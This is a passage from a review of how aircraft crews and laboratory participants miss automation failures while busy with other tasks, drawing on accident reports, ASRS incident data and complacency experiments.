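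This case is weak evidence about fault diagnosis itself. The crew finished checking the gear in roughly the first 25 minutes. They spent much of the remaining time preparing the cabin for an evacuation, and the captain had not given the flight attendants a time limit. The fuel also ran down at a steady rate that anyone in the cockpit could have calculated, unlike an automated system that fails without notice.

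**China Airlines 006.** On 19 February 1985 a Boeing 747 was cruising at 41,000 feet on its way from Taipei to Los Angeles when its outer right engine failed to respond to the throttle and then stopped. The autopilot could not move the rudder, so it kept the wings level by turning the control wheel further and further left. After two and a half minutes it could turn the wheel no further, and the aircraft began to roll right. The bank had reached 64 degrees when the captain disconnected the autopilot to lower the nose. The aircraft rolled onto its back and fell more than 30,000 feet before he regained control. All 274 people on board survived, two with serious injuries.

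According to the NTSB's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986), the captain disconnected the autopilot 3 minutes 40 seconds after the engine trouble began. For most of that time, the instrument that displays the aircraft's attitude would have been little help to him, because it showed the wings level or tilted slightly to the left until 52 seconds before he disconnected the autopilot. The useful sign was the turning of the control wheel, but the wheel was not part of a pilot's normal scan, and he would have felt it turning only if he had been holding it. He had been trained to disconnect the autopilot when the engine failed, and the Board thought that flying by hand would have alerted him.

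The flight engineer worked on the engine. The captain followed his efforts and then, according to the Board, fixed his attention on the falling airspeed. The attitude indicator was right beside the airspeed indicator, so the effort of moving his eyes cannot explain why he missed the bank. He was watching one dangerous consequence of the engine fault, the loss of airspeed, and neglecting another, the bank, so the failure he missed was not a separate one. The case is an example of tunnelling, but only partly one of diagnosis.

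Fatigue is a competing explanation. It was 02:14 in Taiwan, four or five hours after the captain's usual bedtime, and the flight had lasted about ten hours. The Board rejected this explanation because he had rested for five hours on board and was alert to the problem as it developed. That evidence is not conclusive, because a tired pilot might follow one instrument closely and neglect the rest.

Adam Air Flight 574, a Boeing 737, crashed into the sea off Sulawesi on 1 January 2007, killing all 102 people on board. Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee reported in 2008 that both pilots had spent at least the last 13 minutes of the flight preoccupied with a fault in the inertial reference system, which supplies the aircraft's position and attitude. While troubleshooting, they switched one of the system's two units to another mode, which disconnected the autopilot. The aircraft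 began to roll slowly to the right. A recorded voice warned them when the bank passed 35 degrees, but they did not level the wings in time.

Of the three accidents, this one is the most similar to Eastern 401, since both pilots were diagnosing a fault while the aircraft left its intended path. Their work on the fault also disturbed the autopilot.

### Qantas Flight 32

A crew can have far more to diagnose and still keep control. On 4 November 2010, an engine on a Qantas Airbus A380 burst a few minutes after take-off from Singapore, and debris damaged the wing and many of the aircraft's systems. According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's 2013 report, the crew stayed near Singapore and spent about 50 minutes working through the procedures for the fault messages on their displays. They then landed safely, and none of the 469 people on board was hurt.

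This crew had five pilots in the cockpit, including two senior captains who were there to carry out checks. The captain could keep flying while the first officer dealt with the messages and the others helped. They also knew from the first minutes that the aircraft was badly damaged, whereas the Eastern crew's aircraft had nothing wrong with it except a burned-out bulb. A minor fault may be more dangerous in this respect, because it gives the crew no reason to worry about anything else. But one success cannot show whether the extra pilots, the division of work or the obvious danger made the difference.

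### The limits of accident reports

Accident reports show that experienced crews can miss a failure for minutes while working on another fault, even with three or four people in the cockpit and a working alert. The reports cannot be used to estimate how often this happens, because no one investigates a flight that lands late after one pilot changed a bulb while the other watched the altimeter. The NTSB acknowledged in its Eastern report that distractions usually do not affect the rest of the flight, because they are short or because crews fit them into their routine.

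The history of the China Airlines aircraft includes two of the missing cases, in which a crew handled a fault without an accident. According to the NTSB, the same engine had lost power at high altitude on 15 February and again on 18 February. Both times the crew restarted it at a lower altitude and finished the flight. Crews therefore dealt with much the same fault three times in five days and lost control once. Investigators learned of the two earlier flights only because they checked the logbook after the accident.

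Hindsight also affects how people judge a crew. A reader of the Eastern report knows that the chord at 23:40:38 was the most important sound of the flight, but to the crew it was half a second of noise during a conversation. Both the United and the Qantas crews circled near an airport for a long time to prepare carefully for landing. The United crew's fuel readings showed that they did not have enough fuel for the delay, which is a better reason to call them preoccupied and the Qantas crew methodical than how the flights ended. For many other decisions, there is no standard independent of the outcome.

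Even a detailed report may contain little direct evidence of where a pilot's attention was. The voice recorder on China Airlines 006 kept only the last 30 minutes, so it had recorded over the upset by the time the aircraft landed. The account of the captain's fixation on airspeed therefore rests on the flight data and on what the crew said afterwards. The crew were mistaken about other things, as the NTSB concluded that their attitude indicators had not failed and the other three engines had not lost power, contrary to what they believed.

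Similar findings in several reports are not fully independent confirmation either. The China Airlines report cites the Eastern one, and the Indonesian committee's statement of the cause of the Adam Air crash closely resembles the NTSB's wording from 1973. Investigators who know a famous case may be quicker to see its pattern in a new one.

A collection of accidents, such as the 37 that the NTSB reviewed in 1994, can show what share of accidents caused by poor monitoring happened while the crew were diagnosing a fault. Working out whether diagnosis raises the risk also requires knowing how much of their flying time crews spend on it. Suppose that 30% of these accidents happened during diagnosis. If crews spend 1% of their flying time on diagnosis, such an accident is about 42 times as likely in a minute of diagnosis as in any other minute. If they spend 30% of their time on it, the risk is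 the same.

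## Altitude deviations and other incidents reported by pilots

Crews stray from their assigned altitude far more often than they crash, usually without consequence. Pilots have described thousands of these deviations to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which NASA has run for the FAA since 1976. Unlike accident files, the reports include cases in which a colleague, a controller or a chime alerted the pilot in time to correct the mistake. Researchers have used the reports to find out what crews were doing when they stopped monitoring, and how often they were working on a fault.

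### Why the counts are not rates

Pilots and controllers send their reports to ASRS voluntarily, and nobody verifies them. According to *Altitude Deviations* (Palmer, Hutchins and colleagues, 1993), pilots may report an incident to warn others of a hazard or to get limited immunity from legal action over it. The immunity matters because the FAA can fine a pilot who leaves an assigned altitude, or suspend the pilot's licence.

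Damos and Tabachnick (2001), in *The Effect of Interruptions on Flight Crew Performance*, point out that pilots have less reason to report an incident when they don't need the immunity that comes with reporting it. A skipped checklist item leaves no trace outside the cockpit, but a controller can see an altitude deviation on radar. By the early 1990s, a computer that pilots called "The Snitch" also alerted American controllers to these deviations.

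For these reasons, Palmer and colleagues conclude that ASRS reports establish only a minimum number of incidents of each kind. Chappell was more hopeful, arguing in 1994 that many reporters are unlikely to exaggerate or err in the same way, so details that recur across many reports are probably true. This is a fair defence against individual mistakes, but a motive that most reporters share could still bias many reports in the same way.

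The share of altitude deviations in three collections of reports gives an idea of how much depends on who is reporting and why:

- In the first 21 years of ASRS they made up about 35% of reported incidents, according to McElhatton, Buchanan and Drew in ASRS Directline (1998), the system's own periodical.
- The International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body, collects reports that crews file with their own airlines. Margison (2014), in *Altitude Deviations*, a presentation of IATA's data, gives 0.25 altitude deviations per 1,000 flights against 15.4 reports of all kinds, which makes 1.6%.
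- Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, classed 0.4% of the occurrences in its voluntary scheme from 2008 to 2013 as "level busts", the European term for altitude deviations, according to the Flight Safety Foundation.

Definitions of an altitude deviation differ slightly. SKYbrary's *Level Bust* (2026) sets the threshold at 300 feet, or 200 feet where controllers use reduced vertical separation, and notes that other organisations use similar limits. These differences can hardly explain a gap between 0.4% and 35%.

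Trends are just as hard to interpret. A US Airways presentation gives 39,704 altitude deviations in ASRS from 1983 to 1990, or about 5,000 a year. *Pilot error in automated systems shown by altitude deviation reports* (Ritter, 1993) gives more than 8,000 a year. Crews may have made more mistakes, airlines may have flown more, or pilots may have become more willing to report. Learmount wrote on the news site FlightGlobal that a British air traffic manager attributed a rise in UK reports to pilots' greater willingness to report. The manager also admitted that the true number of level busts might be up to three times the number reported.

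IATA's figure is the closest to a rate because the number of flights is also known. Margison counted 9,686 reports from 2009 to 2013, about one for every 4,000 flights. If as many incidents went unreported as the British manager feared, the true figure would be closer to one in 1,300.

### Faults among the distractions

Dismukes, Young and Sumwalt, also writing in ASRS Directline, analysed 107 reports in which a crew neglected one task while attending to another. The crews neglected 21 types of routine task. In 69% of cases, they neglected to monitor either the aircraft's position and status or the pilot who was flying or taxiing. Thirty-one of the incidents were altitude deviations or missed crossing restrictions (instructions to pass a given point at a given altitude).

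Communication distracted the crew in 68 of the 107 incidents, most often a conversation between the pilots or with a flight attendant. Head-down work such as programming the flight computer was a distraction in 22, an abnormal situation in 19 (18%), and looking for other aircraft in 11. These numbers add up to more than 107 because some crews had several distractions. Fault diagnosis was a distraction in a minority of the incidents, probably fewer than 18%, since a crew in an abnormal situation also has to choose a procedure and carry it out.

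As with the accidents, an activity's share of the reported lapses does not alone measure how dangerous it was, because nobody recorded how long crews spent on each activity. If crews spent thirty times as long talking as handling abnormal situations, for example, an hour of handling abnormal situations led to about eight times as many reported lapses as an hour of talking.

Four other groups of researchers sorted reports in their own ways:

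- Sumwalt, Morrison and colleagues, in *What ASRS Data Tell About Inadequate Flight Crew Monitoring*, took 200 reports of monitoring errors by airline crews from 1992 to 1996. In 170 of them the pilots mentioned what else they were doing.
- Damos and Tabachnick searched ASRS for the words "interrupt" and "distract" and kept 172 reports in which an unexpected event with a clear beginning had made a pilot stop a task. They could identify the event in 171.
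- Palmer and colleagues compared 50 altitude deviations in conventional cockpits with 50 in "glass" cockpits, which have flight computers and electronic displays.
- Buono (2014), in *Altitude Deviations*, a companion to Margison's presentation, read a random sample of 369 of IATA's reports from 2013.

| Study | Reports | Category nearest to fault diagnosis | Share of reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sumwalt and colleagues | 170 | Setting aircraft systems or dealing with malfunctions | 25% |
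| Dismukes, Young and Sumwalt | 107 | Abnormal situations | 18% |
| Damos and Tabachnick | 171 | Equipment problems | 12% |
| Palmer and colleagues | 100 | Emergencies and other problems with aircraft systems | 10% at most |
| Buono | 369 | Technical issues | 8% |

The highest figure includes the routine setting of switches. The 12% figure may be too low, because Damos and Tabachnick counted automatic warnings separately, and some of those must have sent a pilot looking for a cause. Adding all the warnings would raise it to 26%. The two lowest figures come from samples of all kinds of altitude deviations, including those in which the crew had misheard the controller rather than been distracted. All the figures except the last come from ASRS, some of them from overlapping years, so their agreement is weaker evidence than five separate confirmations would be.

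The nose-gear light on Eastern 401 drew in the whole crew. Damos and Tabachnick recorded how many pilots each event interrupted, and their data show no sign that equipment problems draw in more of the crew than other events do. Equipment problems interrupted more than one pilot in 11 of 20 reports (55%), compared with 95 of 162 (59%) for all events together. But the numbers are small, and the researchers calculated that they would need about 400 reports to detect a difference between the kinds of event. They also counted only whether a pilot stopped a task, so a pilot who answered a controller in five seconds counted the same as one who spent five minutes on a warning light.

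### Crews who were working on a fault

The individual stories are more informative than the percentages. Three of them come close to the double task.

The earliest of these incidents is in NASA's (1978) study of altitude alerts. A crew came out of icing cloud and descended fast, at about 370 knots and 4,000 feet a minute, to reach a required altitude in time. They switched off the engine anti-ice system, but the light for one engine stayed on, so they began troubleshooting. The pilot flying was also turning the switches on and off. The captain did not make the required call 1,000 feet before the assigned altitude, neither pilot heard the warning bell, and the aircraft descended through the assigned altitude.

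At 4,000 feet a minute, the crew had only 15 seconds between the call and reaching the altitude, so being absorbed in another task even briefly was enough to miss it. The missed bell could be a case of inattentional deafness, but the reporter also gave a simpler explanation, that the cockpit is very noisy at that speed.

In a case from Palmer and colleagues, the crew of a glass-cockpit aircraft were descending on autopilot to 15,000 feet, where the autopilot would level off. The captain was programming a holding pattern (a racetrack course that aircraft fly while they wait) and entered the aircraft's present position by mistake. The aircraft immediately began to turn left. The captain disconnected the autopilot to stop the turn and went back to the computer to find out why the aircraft had turned, while the first officer checked where they should be. Disconnecting the autopilot had also cancelled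 the automatic level-off. A horn sounded at about 14,600 feet, and the captain thought it meant they were still approaching their assigned altitude. The first officer looked up, saw 14,500 feet and pulled the aircraft back up. They had been below 15,000 feet for about 20 seconds.

Both pilots noticed the turn immediately but missed the failure to level off. Palmer and colleagues attribute this to the crew's expectations. An unexpected event attracts attention, but the absence of an expected one does not, especially if it was due at no particular moment. An autopilot quietly ceasing to hold an altitude is an absence of this kind. They also call diagnostic tasks "notorious" for drawing attention away from routine monitoring, citing Eastern 401. Their own incident supports this only in part, because the crew were investigating the same automated system they should have been monitoring.

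The third crew, in the collection by Dismukes, Young and Sumwalt, had several equipment malfunctions in quick succession among thunderstorms. Then, in cruise at 29,000 feet, the cabin began to lose pressure. Their troubleshooting failed, and they asked to descend. American crews set their altimeters to a standard pressure above 18,000 feet and must reset them to the local pressure on the way down. Both pilots forgot, and the aircraft was 300 feet low when they reached 13,000 feet. Checking the altimeters more often would not have helped, because they showed the wrong altitude. The pilots forgot something they had intended to do, which is the failure of prospective memory that Dismukes describes, and they forgot it after the troubleshooting rather than during it.

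In one of these reports, the pilot at the controls was busy with the fault. In another, the fault was in the autopilot's programming, and in the third, the crew forgot a step. None is a clear example of automation failing by itself while people diagnose an unrelated fault.

### Lapses with no fault to work on

The same collections include automation that failed, or seemed to have failed, while the crew were doing something ordinary or nothing in particular.

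A glass-cockpit crew described by Palmer and colleagues was descending to 3,000 feet on autopilot while running a checklist and discussing the approach. The autopilot indicated that it had captured the altitude, but the aircraft kept descending. The crew found out when a controller told them to climb, by which time they were at 2,200 feet. The pilot who reported the incident had never known that type of aircraft to miss an altitude, and suspected that its reliability had led to complacency.

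NASA's 1978 study includes a case with even less to distract the crew. An Air Force Reserve crew in a C-130 transport had been cruising at 18,000 feet on autopilot when a controller asked them to check their altitude. They had sunk to 17,000 feet and were still descending at about 150 feet a minute. The reporter clearly remembered engaging altitude hold, but the crew switched off the autopilot before anyone checked whether altitude hold was still on. The aircraft had no altitude alert. The pilot wrote that after hours of perfect performance by an autopilot, one tends to leave the altimeter out of the scan. If the aircraft sank at the same rate throughout, the crew missed the descent for almost seven minutes, compared with two and a half minutes for the final descent of Eastern 401. A long detection delay therefore does not by itself show that a crew were absorbed in a fault.

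Sumwalt and colleagues looked for a link between workload and monitoring errors and were surprised by how many crews had little to do. Pilots mentioned no other flight-related task at the time of the monitoring error in 12% of the reports, one in 28%, and two or more in 60%. (One sentence of the paper puts "sixty" reports in the last group, but the chart shows 60 percent, or 120 reports. Only that figure fits the paper's argument that 40% of crews had at most one task.) Pilots blamed boredom, complacency or too much reliance on automation in 24 reports, and fatigue, stress or illness in 27.

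This is good evidence that overload cannot be the only explanation, but the researchers could count only the tasks that pilots wrote down, and a pilot who reported no other task may have left one out. The number of tasks is also a poor measure of how much attention they demand, since a crew's only task may be chatting to the company on the radio or trying to work out why an engine is failing.

Palmer and colleagues suggest that crews, whether busy or idle, skip checks because doing so almost never has consequences. If the crew set the altitude correctly and the autopilot works, the flight goes the same way with or without the check. By contrast, somebody notices straight away if a pilot fails to program the computer or answer a controller. The researchers suspect that most pilots would rank the call at 1,000 feet above a radio message to their company, but would still quite often send the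 radio message first. They call redundant checking a sort of luxury, which crews give up when they are busy or tired and need it most. On this account, a fault draws attention away from monitoring because it requires a response, and any other task that requires one could have the same effect.

### How far aircraft strayed, and who noticed

Altitude deviations accounted for 54% of the 228 consequences that Sumwalt and colleagues recorded in their 200 reports, followed by departures from the intended course at 17%. In the reports that gave a figure, the aircraft was on average 1,100 feet from its assigned altitude when somebody noticed. At that time, controllers in the United States normally separated aircraft flying below 29,000 feet by 1,000 feet vertically, so an average deviation could take an aircraft to the altitude of the next one above or below.

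The deviations ranged from 100 to 12,000 feet, and a few very large ones pull the average above the typical deviation. A 1982 ASRS study, summarised by McElhatton, Buchanan and Drew, found a mean of 1,080 feet and an exponential distribution, in which small deviations are common and large ones increasingly rare. With that distribution, the median is the mean multiplied by the natural logarithm of 2, or about 750 feet, and the share of deviations above 1,000 feet is e^(−1,000/1,080), or 40%. Even these figures probably overstate the typical lapse, because a pilot who drifts 200 feet and corrects it has little to report.

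Few of the deviations brought aircraft close together. Buono found reduced separation in 0.5% of the IATA sample, or about two of 369 reports. McElhatton, Buchanan and Drew reviewed 172 missed crossing restrictions and judged that more than 95% had a minimal effect on safety or efficiency.

The person who noticed the error was often outside the aircraft. In the 187 reports where Sumwalt and colleagues could tell how the error was detected, flight crews detected 100, controllers 84 and onboard alerts 23, with some detected in two ways at once. The researchers had expected the alerts to rank first. In NASA's 1978 study, a controller was the first to detect the problem in 18 of 32 cases, a crew member in 11 and the altitude alert in one. A controller does not share the crew's distraction, so in the terms of the earlier example with two pilots, the controller's glances are independent of theirs.

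These numbers overstate how often controllers caught deviations and understate how often the alerts did. Pilots have the most reason to file a report for immunity when a controller has caught them. In the IATA sample, where immunity from the FAA is not the motive, crews noticed 70% of the deviations and controllers 29%. The 1978 study was also unlikely to include flights on which the alert worked properly, because NASA's researchers had searched 6,511 reports for those that mentioned a problem with it.

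The study is more useful for explaining why crews missed the alert. Crews were distracted in 23 of the 32 cases, usually by controllers' instructions, other traffic or routine procedures. Some pilots had also stopped paying attention to the sound. Many aircraft used the same signal for approaching the assigned altitude and for leaving it, and one pilot estimated hearing it 360 times a month. A crew that hears a chime on every normal descent can easily mistake a warning for a routine chime, as the captain who was programming the holding pattern did years later.

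Buono also found that the autopilot was on in 89% of the deviations for which crews mentioned it. Airliners spend most of each flight on autopilot, so this figure alone is weak evidence that the autopilot contributed to the deviations.

Accident figures have a stronger form of the same selection bias. In its 1994 review of 37 major airline accidents that it attributed mainly to the crew, the NTSB found that failures to monitor or to challenge a colleague had contributed to 31, or 84%. When one pilot makes a mistake, the other usually has a chance to catch it, and the sample excludes flights on which the other pilot did so, which makes a high share almost inevitable. The category also combines crew members who missed a problem with those who noticed it but did not press the point, such as, arguably, the flight engineer on United 173. The 84% figure shows that monitoring is an important defence,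 but it does not measure how often monitoring fails.

### Competing tasks on ordinary flights

Incident reports, read alone, could exaggerate the danger of doing two things at once in a cockpit. For *Concurrent Task Demands in the Cockpit*, Loukopoulos, Dismukes and Barshi observed crews from the jump seats of two major airlines. Interruptions were frequent, and pilots constantly had to suspend tasks, put them off or fit one into the gaps of another. The crews coped well in the 60 flights that the researchers formally observed. When asked about the disruptions afterwards, pilots did not consider them threatening, and some hardly seemed to have noticed them.

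The same group was not entirely reassured by this, and argued in AeroSafety World (2009) that commercial pressure, growing traffic and pilots' overestimation of their own abilities had made situations with appreciable hidden risk seem routine. Sixty flights are too few to settle the matter, because even if none had included a serious lapse, the true frequency could still be as high as one flight in 20 at the usual 95% confidence level. Pilots may also be more careful with a researcher sitting behind them.

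The observed flights show that competing tasks are a normal part of the job, so finding one in an incident report is weak evidence that it caused the incident. Comparing crews with a fault to crews without one would settle the question, but an observer in a jump seat could not join enough flights to do so. At IATA's rate, the observer would need to join about 4,000 flights to expect a single reported altitude deviation, and about 50,000 to expect one in which the crew also mentioned a technical problem.

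## Experiments on monitoring under several tasks

In a laboratory, researchers can control when automation fails and how much other work people have at the time. The psychologist Raja Parasuraman and his colleagues at the Catholic University of America in Washington ran the experiments that much of the later research builds on. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) covers two experiments with 40 people in total, one with several tasks and one with monitoring alone. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), an earlier report for the US Navy, describes the first experiment in more detail.

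### The 1993 experiment

Twenty-four adults worked on a simplified flight simulation on a personal computer. It had three tasks, each in its own window:

- *Tracking.* A circular symbol kept drifting, and the participant used a joystick to hold it in the centre of the window.
- *Fuel management.* The participant kept two main tanks at a set level by switching on pumps that drew from several supply tanks. The pumps ran at different rates, and now and then one stopped for a minute.
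- *Engine monitoring.* Four meters showed temperatures and pressures. Each pointer normally wavered around the middle of its scale, and a malfunction moved it off centre.

Participants always did the tracking and fuel management by hand, while the computer monitored the meters. Sixteen malfunctions occurred every ten minutes. When the computer detected one, a red light came on and the computer corrected the fault within four seconds. If it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press a key before the fault cleared by itself.

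Some participants had automation of constant reliability. For half of them, the automation caught 14 of the 16 malfunctions in every ten-minute block (87.5%), and for the other half it caught nine (56.25%). For everyone else, its reliability alternated between these two levels from block to block. Each person completed four half-hour sessions, and the researchers switched the automation off without warning for the last 20 minutes of the fourth.

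Before that point, participants encountered 20 automation failures if reliability was constantly high, 70 if it was constantly low, and 45 if it was variable. Since 45 is also the average of 20 and 70, the constant and variable groups differed in how predictable the automation was, but hardly at all in how often it failed. Parasuraman and his colleagues expected predictability to matter because the psychologist Ellen Langer had proposed that people who repeatedly encounter a device in the same form settle on a view of it early and stop revising it.

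The two groups did not differ significantly in the first ten minutes, but did in every later block. Overall, the constant group caught about a third of the failures and the variable group more than four-fifths. When the automation stopped working altogether, the constant group improved but never reached the variable group's level. Both groups had detected malfunctions well when they practised by hand. Within the constant group, detection did not differ significantly between high and low reliability, which surprised the researchers. But with only about six people at each level, they could have detected only a large difference.

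The researchers told everyone to concentrate on tracking and fuel, while also making them responsible for catching whatever the automation missed. The constant group's tracking and fuel management were no better than the variable group's, although it might have put more effort into those tasks because of the instructions. Moray's objection that rare checking can be sensible is less convincing here, because people gained nothing measurable by neglecting the meters.

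The ten-second limit makes the detection rates lower than they would be for a slower failure. If the glances that reveal a fault come at random, catching a third of the ten-second faults takes one such glance every 25 seconds on average, and catching four-fifths takes one every six seconds. A pilot averaging one revealing glance every 25 seconds would have less than a 1% chance of missing the two-minute descent in the earlier example. The experiment is good evidence that the two groups monitored differently, but a poor guide to how often a supervisor would miss a failure that lasts for minutes.

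### With and without other tasks

In the second experiment, the other 16 participants monitored only the engine meters. Parasuraman and colleagues report that detection was very efficient and unaffected by the automation's reliability.

| Other tasks | Who dealt with the malfunctions | Detection by participants |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking and fuel | Participants, by hand | High |
| Tracking and fuel | Automation of variable reliability | More than four-fifths |
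| Tracking and fuel | Automation of constant reliability | About a third |
| None | Automation, constant or variable | Very efficient |

People became much worse at detecting automation failures only when they had other tasks and the automation behaved the same way throughout. In 1989, Thackray and Touchstone found little sign of complacency among people watching a simulated air traffic display with a computer aid that sometimes failed, perhaps because the participants had no other tasks.

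Extra tasks make monitoring worse even without automation. Parasuraman, Bahri and Molloy (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, the first report in the Navy series, had eight people do the same three tasks by hand, singly and in combination. Their monitoring got worse with a second task and worse again with a third. The researchers thought the main reason was a shortage of mental resources, though their results also fitted a simpler explanation, that people can look at only one window at a time.

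One weakness of the 1993 paper's comparison between one task and three is that different people took part in the two experiments. *Detecting automation failures in a simulated supervisory control environment* (2019) describes a larger study that avoided this problem by having each of 96 people supervise three automated displays under both high and low workload. They were worse at detecting automation failures when the workload was high. This is close to a direct test of the first of the three questions, and the answer is that other tasks do harm monitoring.

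### How often the automation fails

Even the most reliable automation in the 1993 experiment missed a malfunction every five minutes on average. No airline would accept that failure rate in an autopilot, and critics said it made the experiment a poor model of a cockpit. Frequent failures might keep people alert, so the experiment could understate how poorly pilots monitor automation. But they also give people many more chances to miss something than a pilot has in a year, so the experiment could instead overstate the problem.

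Molloy and Parasuraman answered the complaint in 1996 with *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure*. They used the same kind of simulation, but the automation failed only once. People were less likely to catch this failure when they also had tracking and fuel-management tasks than when monitoring was their only task. The effect of other tasks therefore did not depend on frequent failures.

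Fewer people also caught the failure when it came late in the session than when it came early, a decline known as the vigilance decrement. If someone misses a failure while diagnosing another fault late in a long shift, both the diagnosis and the time on task may have contributed.

As Begault and colleagues describe, this realism limits each session to a single observation. If six of twelve people caught the failure, for example, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from 21% to 79%. Half an hour with a computer also cannot build the trust that people develop over years of using a dependable machine.

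Other researchers have varied reliability more widely, and their results conflict. Singh, Tiwari and Singh tested 120 non-pilots on a similar simulation, with reliability held constant at a low, moderate or high level. High reliability made people worse at detecting malfunctions, contrary to the 1993 result. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, a paper on a questionnaire about people's tendency towards complacency, cites further evidence for this pattern. In one experiment it cites, people caught more failures when the automation was less reliable, but they still did worse than when doing the task by hand.

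In *Detecting automation failures in a simulated supervisory control environment*, however, detection stayed much the same whether a display was 70%, 85% or 95% reliable, probably because each participant watched all three displays at once. Eye tracking showed that participants divided their attention about equally among the displays. The researchers concluded that people who monitor several automated displays tend by default to trust the system as a whole instead of judging each display separately. An experiment in which each person sees only one level of reliability is a better model of a pilot with one autopilot. Most evidence from such experiments suggests that people monitor more reliable automation less well, so the frequent failures in the 1993 experiment probably made participants more watchful than real supervisors would be.

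### Eyes and attention

In the early experiments, the tracking task was in the middle of the screen and the engine meters were off to one side, which might have been why participants missed failures. Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1997), in *Automation-induced monitoring inefficiency*, tested this by moving the meters to the centre. Twelve non-pilots completed four half-hour sessions over two days, six with constant reliability of 87.5% and six with variable reliability. As before, monitoring was poor when reliability was constant but not when it varied, and the researchers again found no sign that one group had sacrificed one task for another.

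In the SEEV model, moving the meters to the centre reduces the effort of looking at them but does not change how often people expect something to happen there. The move did not solve the problem, which suggests that low expectancy matters more than effort. But there were only twelve participants, and detection rates do not show where they looked. They could have kept looking at the tracking and fuel windows, wherever these were on the screen.

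In the same year, Duley and colleagues went further and laid the engine display over the tracking display, so that anyone who was tracking was looking at both. Participants still missed failures, so they seem to have had the meters in view without taking in the readings. Similarly, in Mumaw and Billman's example, most of the pilots who missed the wrong autopilot mode had looked straight at it.

People also look less at what they trust. In 2005, Metzger and Parasuraman studied air traffic controllers who had a computer aid for detecting conflicts between aircraft. When the aid missed a conflict, the controllers were less likely to notice it than when they had no aid, and eye tracking suggested that they had looked at the radar display less. Supervisors can thus fail by not looking or by looking without noticing, and moving a display addresses only the first problem.

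How often people detect a failure also depends on its type. In *Detecting automation failures in a simulated supervisory control environment*, people failed to detect automation misses about 2.5 times as often as false alarms. A false alarm puts something on the screen for people to check, but a miss does not, so it resembles an autopilot that stops holding an altitude without any alert.

### Experts, practice and instructions

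In 2010, Parasuraman and the psychologist Dietrich Manzey reviewed this research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. They concluded that complacency arises when people have several tasks at once and the manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. It affects both experts and novices, and simple practice does not eliminate it.

Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training and instructions do not prevent *automation bias*, in which people follow an automated recommendation without checking it against other information, or fail to act because the aid did not prompt them. People sometimes quote the review as having found this about complacency. The finding may well carry over, since Parasuraman and Manzey argued that the two problems overlap and that attention is central to both. One difference is that a supervisor who is busy with another task may not have looked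 at anything, whereas someone who accepts bad advice from a computer has at least looked at the advice.

The 1993 experiment tested the effect of instructions imperfectly, because the researchers asked participants both to focus on the other two tasks and to catch what the automation missed. An instruction to give the meters priority might have worked better.

The evidence on practice is a little stronger. In the 1993 study, two hours with the simulation did not close the gap between the two groups. More practice with automation that always behaves the same way may only strengthen people's initial view of it. In *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) found that changing the routine by handing the automated task back to participants for short periods can improve monitoring.

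Metzger and Parasuraman's results with controllers show that professional experience does not make people immune to automation's effect on monitoring. A controller or pilot may check more often than a student but still check less often with automation than without it. The detection rates from the 1993 experiment should therefore not be applied to airline crews, even if the direction of the effect is the same.

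### Replications and pooled results

The review is not an independent check on the earlier experiments, because Parasuraman was an author of many of them. Some of the replications are not independent either, because Indramani Singh was an author of the 1993 paper, the 1997 experiment and the study of 120 people. The 2019 study is better evidence for the effect of workload, because a different group ran it with a different simulation.

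Another team, Bailey and Scerbo (2007), had people fly a simulated aircraft by hand while monitoring automated systems, and found that people who trusted the systems more monitored them less well (*Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*). The effects of trust have not always replicated. Griffiths and colleagues studied how people performed when they had to take a task back from automation. When the automation had taken over more of the decision, people whose trust was already high responded almost ten seconds more slowly for each further point of trust. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* reports a later experiment that found no such effect. In that experiment, people who reported a higher workload were less accurate after the automation had gone. This is consistent with load doing harm, but it is only a correlation,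 and people may have reported a higher workload because they were struggling.

Two meta-analyses are relevant, though neither directly compares monitoring with and without other tasks. In 2007, Wickens and Dixon pooled studies of imperfect automated aids and found that an aid's reliability affected performance more when people had a high workload, which suggests that busy people depend more on automation. Onnasch and colleagues found in 2014 that automating more of a task reduces people's workload and improves results while the automation works, but makes people perform worse when it fails. More automation therefore gives someone more time to diagnose another fault, but makes it harder for them to cope if the automation fails too.

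### Tracking and fuel management are not diagnosis

None of these experiments gave people a separate fault to diagnose. They answer the first of the three questions, whether another task harms monitoring, but offer no evidence on the second, whether diagnosis does more harm than other work. Parasuraman and colleagues chose these tasks because both pilots and people who had never flown could do them, and because they preferred experimental control to realism at this early stage.

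It is hard to predict from these tasks how diagnosing a fault would affect monitoring. Tracking occupies the eyes and one hand almost continuously, so it competes with looking at the meters, while someone thinking about the cause of a fault may have both free. If Lavie is right that perceptual load makes people miss things and memory load makes them more distractible, tracking could harm monitoring more than diagnosis does. But a person can leave a tracking task for a second and resume it from what is on the screen, which is seldom possible with a half-finished diagnosis.

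The timing also differs. Participants in the simulation had the same three tasks throughout, so they could settle into a pattern of looking from window to window, whereas a fault interrupts a pattern the supervisor already has. Participants also risked nothing by missing a failure, and most were not pilots. A real crew is better trained, and the danger it faces gives it much stronger reasons to keep checking, but also a stronger reason to keep working on the fault.

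These participants came closest to handling a fault when one of the fuel pumps stopped. They had to notice that it had stopped and move fuel by another route to keep the tanks at the right level. They did not have to find out why it had stopped, and it became available again after a minute whatever they did.

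## Experiments in which the operator had a fault to work on

In 1989, Moray and Rotenberg published an experiment in which people had to deal with one fault while another developed. *Developing a Model of Cognitive Lockup for User Interface Engineering* (Mioch, Looije and Neerincx, 2010) describes the design. Participants supervised a simulated system with four subsystems, in which flowing liquid carried heat. One scenario had a single fault, and another had a second fault that occurred in a different subsystem before anyone could have dealt with the first. Participants turned their attention to the second fault much later than to the first.

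Moray and Rotenberg used the term *cognitive lockup* for the tendency to deal with disturbances one at a time, and attributed the delay to people's limited capacity to process information. Lockup overlaps with attentional tunnelling, but a supervisor who sensibly fixes a burst pipe before a dripping valve shows only lockup.

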